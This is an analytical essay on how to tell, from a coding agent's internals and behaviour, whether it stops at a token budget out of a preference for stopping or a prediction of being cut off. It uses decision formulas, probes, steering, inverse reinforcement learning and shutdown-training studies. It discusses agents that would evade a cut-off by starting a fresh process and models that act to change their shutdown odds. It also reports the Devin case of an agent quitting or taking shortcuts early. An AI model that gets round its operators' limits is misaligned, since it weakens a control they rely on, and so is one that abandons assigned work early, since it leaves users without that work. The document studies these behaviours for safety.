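# Telling a stopping preference apart from a prediction of being halted inside a model

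## Two reasons an agent may stop at its limit

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next step. Whoever runs it usually sets a limit, such as a deadline, a number of steps or a budget of tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes). Suppose a company gives an agent 100,000 tokens to repair the failing tests in a large codebase. After the agent has used 95,000, most of the tests pass. It opens no more files, writes a short note on what still fails, and ends the run with nearly 5,000 tokens left.

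Two different agents could have done this. One of them has a goal of staying within the limit. The other has no such goal but expects an outside program to cut it off at 100,000 tokens, so it leaves a readable note, which serves its task better than a half-edited file. As long as the cut-off works, the company gets the same repaired tests and note from both.

An agent in a real product may well have both a number to aim at and a real prospect of being interrupted. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, documentation for developers who build agents on the company's Claude models, describes a running countdown of tokens that the model sees and uses to pace itself. This budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it when stopping in the middle of an action would be more disruptive than finishing. A separate setting cuts off any single response that grows too long, and Anthropic tells developers who want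 a hard cap on cost to use both.

"Goal" and "belief" here name roles in producing action. A goal is whatever in the agent ranks outcomes and pushes its choices toward the higher-ranked ones, and a belief is whatever represents how things are or will be and shifts those choices when it changes. Neither word implies that the agent experiences anything. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a thermostat, which plausibly represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70, whatever one thinks about minds. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise ascribes beliefs to AI systems without any commitment to "mind" or "consciousness". The two roles need separating because, as Chalmers also explains, a system can represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about, and finding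 the concept active inside the system does not show which. In the same way, finding "this run ends by 100,000 tokens" active inside an agent does not show whether the agent predicts that ending or aims for it.

### Four explanations for one act

An agent has a stopping preference if its goals rank staying within the limit above going past it, even when nothing would halt the agent. In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson propose a related but more extreme design, an AI whose only final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, is to be shut down. They suggest that one could define shutdown as the system's use of computing power falling below a threshold. The coding agent's preference would be much milder. The agent also has the goal of fixing the tests, so it has no reason to quit at the first token, but it ranks a run that ends at 95,000 tokens above a somewhat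 more productive one that ends at 120,000.

A halt forecast is the agent's internal estimate of how likely something outside is to cut it off. The prompt can supply one directly. In *Agent in a Bottle*, a 2026 study of agents that build cheap, reusable tools, the task description gives the agent commands for checking its time and spending, and includes the warning that "the harness will stop when either budget is exhausted". The harness is the program that runs the agent. The forecast leads to an early finish only if the halt would spoil something the agent has a stake in, in this case working code and a usable note. An agent with no stake in how its run ended could be certain of the cut-off and still keep working until it was halted.

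An agent also needs information to forecast a halt, and agents differ in how much they get. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, only two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, automatically receive updates on how much room remains in the context window, the stretch of text that a model can refer to at once. After one command, the update might report that 35,000 of 200,000 tokens have been used. Other models get a countdown only if a developer sets one up. In some runs, the model has no part in the stopping. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) gives the example of a made-up support ticket with a budget of two cents. The first reply costs one cent and the next could cost up to 1.46 cents, so the application never sends the second request. Nothing inside the model explains that stop, so such cases don't help distinguish a stopping preference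 from a prediction of being halted.

An agent may also stop at its limit because it was instructed to. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the coding agent Codex should stop substantive work when it reaches its budget, summarize progress and blockers, and name the next useful step. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a prompt that requests a solution "while staying strictly within your allocated token budget". An agent that complies may not care about the limit itself or expect to be cut off. Unlike an agent with a stopping preference, it would keep working if the user withdrew the request.

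The remaining candidate is a learned stopping rule, a trained link from "little budget left" to "stop" that uses neither a goal nor a forecast when it operates. It could arise if training rewarded runs that ended under budget and the model learned the simplest way to get that reward. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) makes the same distinction for deception. A dog that whines at the door, gets let out and then plays in the garden may be trying to influence its owner's beliefs, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. The paper suggests watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Its machine example is a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, which probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. An agent that wraps up at 95,000 could be following a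 learned rule of this sort, and that is hard to rule out even with full access to the model's internals.

A real agent may stop for a mix of reasons. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a view in which reward "chisels" a combination of context-dependent patterns into a model instead of giving it one overall aim. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, uses the word "kludge" for a pattern that pursues a set of stand-in aims tailored to whatever training happened to select. A coding agent might stop by reflex on short jobs and weigh the chance of a cut-off on long ones, while an instruction in the prompt encourages it to stop on both. For such an agent, it makes sense to ask how much each cause contributes and in which situations.

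### Where the explanations part

The two explanations predict different behavior when the enforcement changes but the stated budget stays the same. In the table below, the stated budget is still 100,000 tokens, and the agent knows how the cut-off has changed.

| Explanation | Nothing enforces the limit any more | The cut-off moves to 150,000 | The agent can get round the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
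| Stopping preference | Wraps up near 95,000 | Wraps up near 95,000 | Leaves the way round alone |
| Halt forecast | Works on while the work seems worthwhile | Wraps up near 145,000 | Has a reason to use it |
| Instruction | Wraps up if told to stay within 100,000 | Wraps up near 95,000, or near 145,000 if told only to finish before the cut-off | Depends on what the instruction covers |
| Learned stopping rule | Wraps up when the countdown runs low | Wraps up when the countdown runs low | Ignores it, but works on if the countdown resets |

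These patterns are tendencies. A weak stopping preference can be outweighed by a strong wish to fix one last test, so a single overrun would not show that the preference is absent. An agent that stops only because it predicts being halted may still have other goals that keep it from tampering with its own controls. A stopping preference and the learned rule also lead to the same behavior in most of the table. Removing the countdown should help to distinguish them, because an agent with a stopping preference has a reason to keep its own tally, while a rule that responds to the countdown would no longer be triggered.

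Many observations fit all four explanations. For example, Anthropic warns that if a developer's software subtracts the tokens already spent and also resends the whole conversation, the countdown falls too fast and Claude wraps up earlier than it needs to. All four predict this, since each can take the countdown as its input.

The last column matters most for safety. To an agent that stops only because it predicts a halt, the limit is an obstacle to the task, which it could remove if it could start a second process with a fresh budget. This would be a minor worry if someone were always watching, but OpenAI tells users that Codex can work for many hours without a check-in once it has a goal to follow. The damage is financial if the limit exists to cap a bill. But if the limit exists so that a person can review the work before the next stage begins, an agent that obeys it only where it is enforced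 weakens a control its operators rely on. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues more generally that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

The cause also affects how to fix an agent, including one that stops too soon. Anthropic notes that when shown a budget far too small for the job, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, Claude may decline the task, shrink it drastically or quit early with a partial result. Anthropic advises raising the budget. If the cause were a prediction of being halted, telling the agent that nothing will interrupt it might be enough, but this would not help an agent with a learned stopping rule.

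### Why the agent's own account does not settle it

Asking the agent why it stopped, or reading the reasoning it writes as it works, may not reveal which of the four explanations is correct. A line such as "I am close to my budget, so I should wrap up" is compatible with all four. The agent may also mention its budget only because it was instructed to. The prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents*, for example, tells the agent to begin each step by stating how many tokens the step will use.

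Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that written reasoning need not reflect the computation that produced the action. Smith and colleagues stress that a language model's beliefs shift easily with its context, so asking it afterwards "Did you expect to be cut off?" may create the expectation that the question asks about.

An agent's written reasoning is still some evidence of why it stopped. Smith and colleagues consider written reasoning a sound guide to deception in the models of late 2025 because, they argue, those models could not carry out a complicated deceptive plan without writing it down. Ending a coding task doesn't require such a plan, so written reasoning is a less reliable guide here.

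The remaining evidence is the agent's behaviour. Smith and colleagues say that an observer who knows any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can reasonably guess the third. With an animal, an observer can usually assume hunger or fear and work out from its movements what it believes. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and behaviour alone cannot determine both, which is why there is interest in evidence from inside the model.

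### Terms for looking inside a model

Okcu and colleagues split an agent's decision into a belief about its situation, a preference over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. Failures in different parts can look alike from outside but need different remedies. The most important belief for stopping is the halt forecast. In the coding agent, this forecast might be 0.95 when the prompt describes a strict harness and 0.05 when it calls the budget a rough guide.

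The preference shows up as a value estimate, an internal quantity that tracks how good the future is expected to be after a given state or action. At 95,000 tokens, the agent's value estimate might be 0.8 for writing the note and 0.5 for opening another file. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. In that field, an action's value is the total future reward expected after it.

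A policy maps the agent's situation to the probabilities of its actions. Luo and colleagues write it as π(a | s), the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. The same agent's policy might give 0.9 to writing the note, 0.08 to opening another file and the rest to everything else. The policy is separate from the value estimate, and the action with the higher value may not get the higher probability.

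If any of these exist in a model, they must be encoded as numbers. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Together, the hidden states make up the model's internal activity. The hidden state when the agent reads "5,000 remaining" will differ from the one when it reads "80,000 remaining". The budget representation is whatever part of the activity encodes how much of the limit is left.

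A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity from this activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a hidden state *h* by a fixed weight, sums the results and adds a constant, giving the reading *w·h + b*. To build one for the remaining budget, a researcher would collect hidden states from many runs in which the true remainder is known, fit the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and then check the readings on new runs. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but Okcu and colleagues caution that this does not show the model uses it when it acts.

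Finding that out requires an intervention such as steering, which adds a chosen direction *d* to the hidden state *h* during a run, at strength α, so that *h* becomes *h + αd*. One then watches how behaviour changes. For example, when the coding agent has 5,000 tokens left, one might push its hidden state toward "plenty remaining" and see whether it starts opening files again.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define activation patching as overwriting some of a model's activity in one run with stored activity from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again with the activity at one layer and one position copied from the Eiffel Tower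 run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", the copied activity was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. For the coding agent, the experimenter would copy activity from a run with 80,000 tokens left into a run with 5,000 left. If the agent still wraps up, the information that made it stop lies somewhere else in the network.

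## Why the same behaviour fits both explanations

If the coding agent weighs its options and wraps up at 95,000 tokens, an observer can infer that it valued stopping more than continuing. The reason is harder to infer, because a preference for stopping and a prediction of being halted can lower the value of further work by the same amount.

Reinforcement learning has a standard example of this. Its agents usually discount rewards, counting them for less the later they come. With a discount factor of γ, a reward *t* steps away gets the weight γ^t. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 one step from now and 0.81 two steps from now.

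### Discounting and the chance of a halt

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe two readings of the discount factor. It can express impatience, a preference for earlier rewards, as when people prefer money today to the same money next year. It can also express the agent's expectation that something outside its control may end the run, and one of their examples is a person shutting down a robot.

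The two explanations give the same numbers. Suppose the run has a probability *p*, called the hazard, of ending after each step. The agent collects a reward *t* steps away only if it gets through *t* chances of a halt, and the probability of that is (1 − *p*)^t. A reward of *r* at that step therefore has an expected value of (1 − *p*)^t × *r*. If *p* equals 1 − γ, this is γ^t × *r*, which is the discounted reward. Because the values match at every step, the totals also match, whatever policy the agent follows.

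One agent earns 1 for each step of work, discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step and expects no halt. It values continuing at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A second agent earns the same rewards and doesn't discount them, but it expects a 10% chance of a halt after each step. It expects to get ten steps on average, so it also values continuing at 10. Both agents would stop if offered 12 to finish now, and both would carry on if offered 8. Because they value continuing equally, no offer of this kind can separate them, whatever its size.

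If both agents are told that the hazard is 2% and believe it, the second agent, the forecaster, values continuing at 1/0.02 = 50, so it turns down the 12 and continues. The discounter had expected no halt, so it now gives a reward one step away a weight of 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882 instead of 0.9. Its value of continuing falls from 10 to 1/(1 − 0.882), or about 8.5, so it takes the 12 and stops.

The identity depends on the hazard being the same everywhere. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant discount factor can misdescribe cases where the chance of termination depends on the agent's situation or actions. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) study such a case in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, where a passenger may interrupt a self-driving car as discomfort builds up. Each action carries a hidden cost, and the probability of an interruption rises with the total. Their agent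 estimates the costs from when the passenger does and doesn't intervene, then uses the predicted chance of an interruption to set a discount factor that changes during the run. A value estimate read from this agent would therefore already include the forecast of being interrupted.

An agent may also be unsure what the hazard is. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, analyse the case where the hazard is constant but unknown. Surviving for a while is evidence that the hazard is low, so the agent's estimate falls as the run goes on. With one choice of starting beliefs, for example, the estimate begins at 0.1 per unit of time and drops to 0.05 after 20 units without a halt. The resulting weights on future rewards follow a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. Psychologists fit the same kind of curve to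 human impatience. A hyperbolic pattern of choices could therefore come from a preference for early rewards or from reasonable uncertainty about how long an opportunity will last.

### A stopping decision at a hard limit

A token budget concentrates the risk of being halted at one point instead of spreading it over every step. Discounting is also only a stand-in for a stopping preference, since an impatient agent wants its rewards soon but doesn't care about the 100,000th token in particular. A simple model of one decision includes the token limit directly.

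Let *h* be the agent's halt forecast, the probability it assigns to a cut-off if it tries to work past the limit. Let *G* be its gain from the extra work, *c* its own cost of overrunning, and *L* its loss if the harness cuts it off in the middle of an edit. Count a clean stop as worth 0. With probability 1 − *h* the agent gets to finish the work, so it gains *G* and bears the cost *c*. With probability *h* it loses *L*. Continuing is therefore worth

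(1 − *h*)(*G* − *c*) − *hL*

and the agent carries on if this is above 0. A stopping preference makes *c* positive, and *G* − *c* is the value if not halted: the value of continuing past the limit on the supposition that no outside halt comes.

With *G* = 5 and *L* = 2, an agent that is 90% sure of a cut-off and has no objection to overrunning (*h* = 0.9, *c* = 0) values continuing at 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.3. An agent that expects no cut-off but strongly objects to overrunning (*h* = 0, *c* = 6.3) values it at 5 − 6.3, which is also −1.3. Both agents stop, and even an observer who could read the value of continuing directly from each would see no difference.

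The value if not halted is +5 for the first agent and −1.3 for the second. An internal test should look for this value because its sign predicts what each agent will do when enforcement lapses. The first will keep working, and the second will still stop.

Mixed cases lie between them. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a cut-off at 0.8 and its own cost of overrunning at 3.5. Continuing is again worth 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.3. This agent has a fairly strong stopping preference, but it still values continuing at +1.5 if not halted, so it would overrun without the cut-off. A test that checked only whether the agent cared about the limit would come back positive and falsely reassure its operators.

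The value of continuing if not halted can also be negative for reasons unrelated to the limit. If the tests already pass and more edits would only do damage, *G* itself might be −1.3, with *c* at 0. Isolating the limit's effect requires comparing the value of the same extra work inside and outside the limit. For the mixed agent those values are 5 and 1.5, so *c*, the value it loses by overrunning, is 3.5.

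The formula also shows why a halt forecast leads to an early stop only if the agent has a stake in how its run ends. If *L* is 0, continuing is worth (1 − *h*)(*G* − *c*), and the sign of this value doesn't depend on *h* unless a halt is certain. The formula doesn't cover a learned stopping rule, because an agent following one doesn't compare values when it stops.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

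Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover an agent's reward from its actions. Researchers must assume how the agent gets from rewards to actions, and the reward they infer depends on that assumption. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) states that many combinations of a reward and a way of planning explain the same behaviour, and that favouring the simplest combination is not enough to find the true one.

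The agent's stopping rate at 95,000 tokens provides too little evidence to determine the four unknowns in the model above. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy over |S| situations and |A| actions has |S|(|A| − 1) free values, since the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. The coding agent at 95,000 tokens is in one situation with two actions, stopping and continuing, so even a perfect record of how often it stops there gives only one number.

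The same paper describes research that used a known goal to infer what professional tennis players believe about their serves. It is safe to assume that the players want to win, so the directions they choose reveal how they think each direction affects their chances.

When an agent's goal is unknown, as it is for a coding agent, the usual approach is to assume that the agent's beliefs are accurate and solve for its reward. If the assumption is wrong, the estimated reward can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions in new conditions. Suppose the operators have disabled the cut-off, but the agent doesn't know this and stops because it expects to be cut off. An observer who assumes the agent's beliefs are accurate will set *h* to 0 and conclude that *c* must be above 5. The observer will then predict that the agent will stay within the limit even after it learns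 that the cut-off is disabled, when in fact it would start to overrun.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove how much ambiguity remains when agents don't discount future rewards by a constant factor per step. Such agents can change their minds as time passes. In the paper's example, an agent can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), exercise (−16) and enjoy the benefits (30). It can also go home, for a reward of 0, either before buying the membership or before exercising. The agent gives a reward *t* steps away the weight 1/(1 + *t*). At the outset, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so buying the membership seems worthwhile. Once the agent has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

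What the agent does next depends on how it handles this conflict. A resolute agent keeps to its first plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership but goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it doesn't buy one. The same reward and discount function thus produce three behaviours, and an observer who assumes the wrong kind of agent will infer the wrong reward.

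Even with the right kind of agent, the reward cannot be fully recovered from behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove this for naïve and sophisticated agents that choose with some randomness but pick better actions more often. For these agents, behaviour determines the reward only up to what they call potential shaping. Two rewards are related in this way if switching from one to the other shifts the value of every action in a given situation by the same amount. The switch leaves the ranking of the actions and the agent's behaviour unchanged, so more data cannot distinguish between the two rewards.

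This ambiguity matters when the discounting changes. Skalse and Abate consider two discount functions that weight the next step differently relative to the present one. They prove that in nearly every environment where the length of a run is bounded, for any reward there is another reward that produces the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second.

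For example, two agents might each be offered 9.5 to stop working. If they continue, the first gets nothing for the current step and 10 on the next, when the tests pass, while the second gets 9 immediately and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, both value continuing at 9 and accept the offer. If the factor rises to 0.98, the first agent values continuing at 9.8 and refuses, while the second still accepts.

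A hazard acts as a discount, so lowering the hazard from 10% to 2% changes the discount function. A complete record of what an agent does under a strict harness can therefore leave open what it would do under a lax one. Skalse and Abate's theorem guarantees only that a rival reward exists. That reward may be very strange, and knowledge of how developers trained the agent might make it implausible. Without such outside knowledge, behaviour under one discount function cannot show which explanation is right.

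### Acting as if a halt could not happen

An agent can also accurately estimate its chance of being halted without that estimate ever showing in its behaviour. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes ways of altering an agent's reward so that it becomes indifferent to some event, such as being switched off. In one method, called effective disbelief, the designer fixes the agent's reward at a constant whenever the event occurs, whatever the agent has done. The agent then acts as if the event could never happen, while its estimate of the probability stays accurate.

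Their example is a bet on a coin toss. An agent that is certain of tails will bet against heads at any odds. So will an agent that thinks heads is quite possible but whose reward is fixed whenever heads comes up, because losing the bet doesn't lower that reward.

To prove this, let *q* be the probability of the event and *k* the fixed reward. Under any policy, the agent expects *qk* + (1 − *q*)*V*, where *V* is its expected reward if the event doesn't happen. If the agent cannot influence *q* (Armstrong and O'Rourke call such an event "unriggable"), only *V* depends on its policy. The agent therefore chooses the policy that makes *V* largest, as would an agent that thought the event impossible.

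They also describe a robot at a concert venue with two jobs. At the door it is meant to give wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later it sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Human staff check the age of only 1% of guests. If the robot maximises its combined reward from both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband. This earns it an average of 0.99 per guest, against about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to those who look old enough. When the designers set its reward to a constant whenever no human checks, the robot behaves as if a check were certain and gives wristbands only to guests it believes are adults.

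The same method could make a coding agent ignore its halt forecast. The operator could decide at random, before the run begins, whether to enforce the limit. That decision is unriggable because the agent cannot influence it, whereas the agent can avoid being cut off by stopping early. Suppose the agent with *h* = 0.9 and *c* = 0 receives a fixed reward *k* in every run with enforcement on. Continuing is then worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9*k* and stopping is worth 0.9*k*, so the agent continues. It acts like an agent that expects no cut-off, although its forecast is still 0.9.

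An observer who inferred this agent's forecast from its behaviour would get it badly wrong. A probe might read the forecast correctly, but a probe reading alone doesn't show whether the agent acts on the forecast.

### Preference defined as reliable choice

Some researchers avoid these difficulties by defining preference as a pattern of behaviour. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) say that an agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose each. They list other possible meanings of "preference", such as representing X as more rewarding than Y, but set them aside. They aim to train agents that never resist shutdown, and the agents' behaviour matters most for that purpose.

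Under this definition, both coding agents prefer wrapping up to continuing, because both choose it every time. But continuing is a different gamble for each, with a 90% chance of a cut-off for one and no chance for the other. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises an earlier result by Thornley about an agent with an off button that someone may press. Given six conditions, such as transitive preferences, the agent chooses according to its preferences between the lotteries its options lead to. Those lotteries already include the agent's forecast of a halt.

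The definition would separate the two agents if an experimenter could offer them a choice between two guaranteed outcomes, such as a run that ends at 95,000 tokens with a few tests failing and one that ends at 120,000 with all of them fixed. The forecaster would always take the longer run, and the agent with the strong stopping preference would take the shorter one. Thornley and colleagues apply their definition to complete runs of known length, in small grid worlds without chance events. A language model, however, has to be told that an outcome is guaranteed, and it has to believe this. An experimenter would therefore need to know the model's forecast already to use the definition this way.

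A follow-up study, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, comes close to offering known gambles by writing the probabilities into the prompt. In one example, a language model has to draft a speech for a mayor. It faces a 60% chance of shutdown after 60,000 timesteps, when its draft would score 4, and a 40% chance of shutdown after 110,000, when its draft would score 9. It can also spend effort to change these chances to 30% and 70%, which lowers the draft's score by one point in either case but raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5.

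The study trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to choose at random between runs of different lengths. It then measured, on 500 prompts of this type, the probability each model gave to the option of influencing its shutdown. Qwen's average fell by about half, from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23.

The stated probabilities determine the model's forecast only if the model accepts them, and its choices cannot confirm that it does. After training, Llama was also reluctant to influence its shutdown in control prompts where doing so raised its score however the run ended. A model that weighed scores and probabilities would have chosen to do so. Llama's reluctance looks more like a learned rule against influencing shutdown.

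### One time limit, two value functions

In reinforcement learning, two agents in the same environment can learn very different values depending on how the developer treats a time limit. Many agents learn a value function, which estimates the value of each situation. After every step, training moves the old estimate toward a target *y*. Normally the target is *r* + γ*v*(*s′*), where *r* is the reward just received and *v*(*s′*) is the agent's current estimate for the situation it has reached. Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping.

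At the time limit, the developer has to choose the target. If the limit counts as a true end, nothing can follow it and the target is just *r*. If the limit is only an interruption, the target remains *r* + γ*v*(*s′*), as though the run had gone on. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the first target is right when the task really does end at the limit, in which case the agent should see how much time remains, and that the second is right when developers use limits only to restart training from varied positions.

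Their simplest example has two positions, A and B. At A the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every step after that. An agent that treats the time limit as the end and can see how much time is left learns to wait until the final step and then jump. That jump is worth 1 because the run ends before the trap gives any negative reward. If training counted rewards past the limit, with a discount factor of 0.9, the trap would be worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Jumping would be worth 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, so the agent would never do it.

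In a second environment, a small grid, reaching one corner gives a reward of 50 and reaching the opposite corner gives 20. Each move subtracts 1, staying put subtracts nothing, and every run ends within three steps. The agent that treats the limit as the end goes to the nearer corner if there is time and otherwise stays where it is. The agent that looks past the limit always heads for the 50. When one step remains, the first agent values a square two moves from the 50 corner at 0, since it can't get there in time. The second agent values the same square at −1 + 0.99 × 49, or about 47.5.

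The contrast also appears in a simulated one-legged robot that Pardo and colleagues trained to hop forward. When training treated a 300-step limit as the true end of the run, the robot learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, gaining distance before a fall that no longer mattered. When training accounted for what would happen after the limit, a robot trained only on 200-step runs learned to hop for at least a million steps.

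Even a fixed time limit looks random to an agent that cannot observe the time. An agent that stays in its starting position throughout runs of *T* steps observes the run ending there with probability 1/*T* per step, while one that always moves away at once never observes a run ending there. A fixed limit can therefore look like a constant hazard, in which case the identity with discounting applies again.

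Agents like these could serve as test cases with a known answer for methods meant to distinguish a stopping preference from a prediction of being halted. *Supervised Reward Inference* similarly recommends first collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards. A developer could train one agent on runs that really end at the limit, with a penalty for being caught mid-task. A second agent could learn to take account of what happens after the limit, but with a penalty for every overrun. The developer could adjust the two penalties until both agents stopped at the same point. A sound method should then show that continuing without being halted has positive value for the first agent and negative value for the second.

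The first agent would need more varied training than Pardo and colleagues gave theirs. If every run ends at the limit, the agent never learns what lies beyond it and has no basis for estimating the value of not being halted. The network also doesn't have to represent the chance of a halt separately, because that chance never changes. A better design would enforce the limit in only some runs and signal to the agent how likely enforcement was. Even if the method worked on such small agents, it might not work on a language model, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

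### Varying the hazard while the reward stays fixed

Behaviour is much more informative when an experimenter can change only the halt forecast. The table below applies the stopping formula to the three agents from before, with *G* = 5 and *L* = 2. Each entry is the value of continuing, and an agent stops when that value is negative.

| Agent's cost of overrunning | *h* = 0 | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 0.8 | *h* = 0.9 | Where the agent switches |
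|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0 | 5.00 | 1.50 | −0.60 | −1.30 | Stops when *h* is above 0.71 |
| *c* = 3.5 | 1.50 | −0.25 | −1.30 | −1.65 | Stops when *h* is above 0.43 |
| *c* = 6.3 | −1.30 | −1.65 | −1.86 | −1.93 | Stops at every *h* |

All three agents stop at *h* = 0.9, but they behave differently as the hazard falls. The switching point is where (1 − *h*)(*G* − *c*) equals *hL*, so it gives the ratio of the value if not halted to the loss from a cut-off. For the mixed agent that ratio is 0.43/0.57, or about 0.75, which matches 1.5 divided by 2. An experimenter who also offered payments for stopping could plot the value of continuing against *h* and read off the value if not halted at *h* = 0.

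Mathematical results on inverse reinforcement learning support this approach. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that choose with a certain kind of randomness, and proves that an observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, from behaviour under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. Two known hazards can serve as the two discount factors, provided that the reward stays the same. The added constant doesn't matter once the observer sets the value of having stopped to 0.

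*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) divides the original ambiguity into two parts. One is superficial, like the difference between a reward function and the same function with every number doubled. The other arises because the observer has watched the agent in too few environments. An observer who can choose the environments can remove this second part, and the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

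A change of conditions does not always let the observer recover the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition that two environments must meet, and some pairs fail it.

Economists face a similar problem when they estimate the discount factor, which measures how much people care about the future. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), they look for something that changes what a person expects to gain later without changing what the person gains now. A harness setting that makes a cut-off more or less likely is one example. But *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) proves that this kind of evidence narrows the discount factor to a finite set, which sometimes contains more than one value.

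Language models make noisy choices, so it makes sense to report a range of explanations for their behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for models playing a game with a known number of rounds left. It estimates the models' preferences and discount factor together with habits such as repeating the last move, planning only one step ahead and occasional lapses. If a candidate explanation gives an observed move a probability of 0.3, that explanation's likelihood is multiplied by 0.3. Explanations that predict the moves equally well have equal likelihoods, so the method keeps them all. For a coding agent seen at only one hazard, the same method would return a curve of pairs of *h* and *c*, including the three pairs that gave −1.3.

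All of this assumes that the agent believes the announcement that changes the hazard, and that the announcement doesn't change what the agent wants. Suppose an experimenter tells the agent that nothing will enforce the 100,000-token limit any more. The agent may suspect a trick and keep its forecast at 0.9, so it keeps stopping and appears to have a stopping preference. It may also take the message to mean that the operators don't mind an overrun, which would lower *c* as well as *h*. An agent with a real stopping preference would then run past the limit and look like a forecaster. Both problems apply to tests on deployed agents, because these tests have to change the expected limit through prompts and settings.

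An agent that stops at every hazard is also hard to interpret. It could have a strong preference for stopping, or it could have learned to stop regardless of the hazard. Raising *G*, the reward for the extra work, would help. If nothing enforces the limit, an agent whose aversion to overrunning is *c* = 6.3 should continue once *G* exceeds 6.3, while an agent following a fixed rule would still stop. But if an agent stops even at the largest reward offered, its *c* may be higher than that reward.

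## What happens when a deployed agent's expected limit changes

Cognition's product announcement *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025) describes something close to a field test of these explanations. After the company moved Devin, its coding agent, to a new Anthropic model, the agent stopped too early. Cognition fixed this by changing the limit the model expected while leaving the real limit unchanged.

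### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its context window

Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the window filled, the agent summarised its progress and became more decisive about making fixes to finish the task. It also took shortcuts or left work unfinished when it estimated that the window was nearly full, even when plenty of room remained. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the term need not imply any feeling.

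Sonnet 4.5's estimates of its remaining context were very precise but consistently too low. This is odd, because the model automatically receives exact updates on how much is left. Cognition doesn't explain the error.

The window also affected how the agent worked before it stopped. It wrote more notes to itself near the end and used more tokens on summaries when the window was shorter. It ran many commands in parallel early in a session and grew more cautious as the limit approached. A single learned stopping rule would not produce such gradual changes, though a collection of learned habits could.

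Cognition first tried to override the behaviour with forceful prompts. Instructions at the start of the conversation weren't enough, so the company added reminders at the end of the prompt. It then enabled a test version of the model's context window that held 1 million tokens, but still capped use at 200,000. After that change, the model behaved normally.

Suppose the agent has used 150,000 tokens. With a 200,000-token window, it has 50,000 left. With a 1,000,000-token window, it seems to have 850,000 left, although Cognition still caps its use at 200,000. Anthropic tells Sonnet 4.5 the size of its available window at the start of every request, so the larger window probably changed the number the model received.

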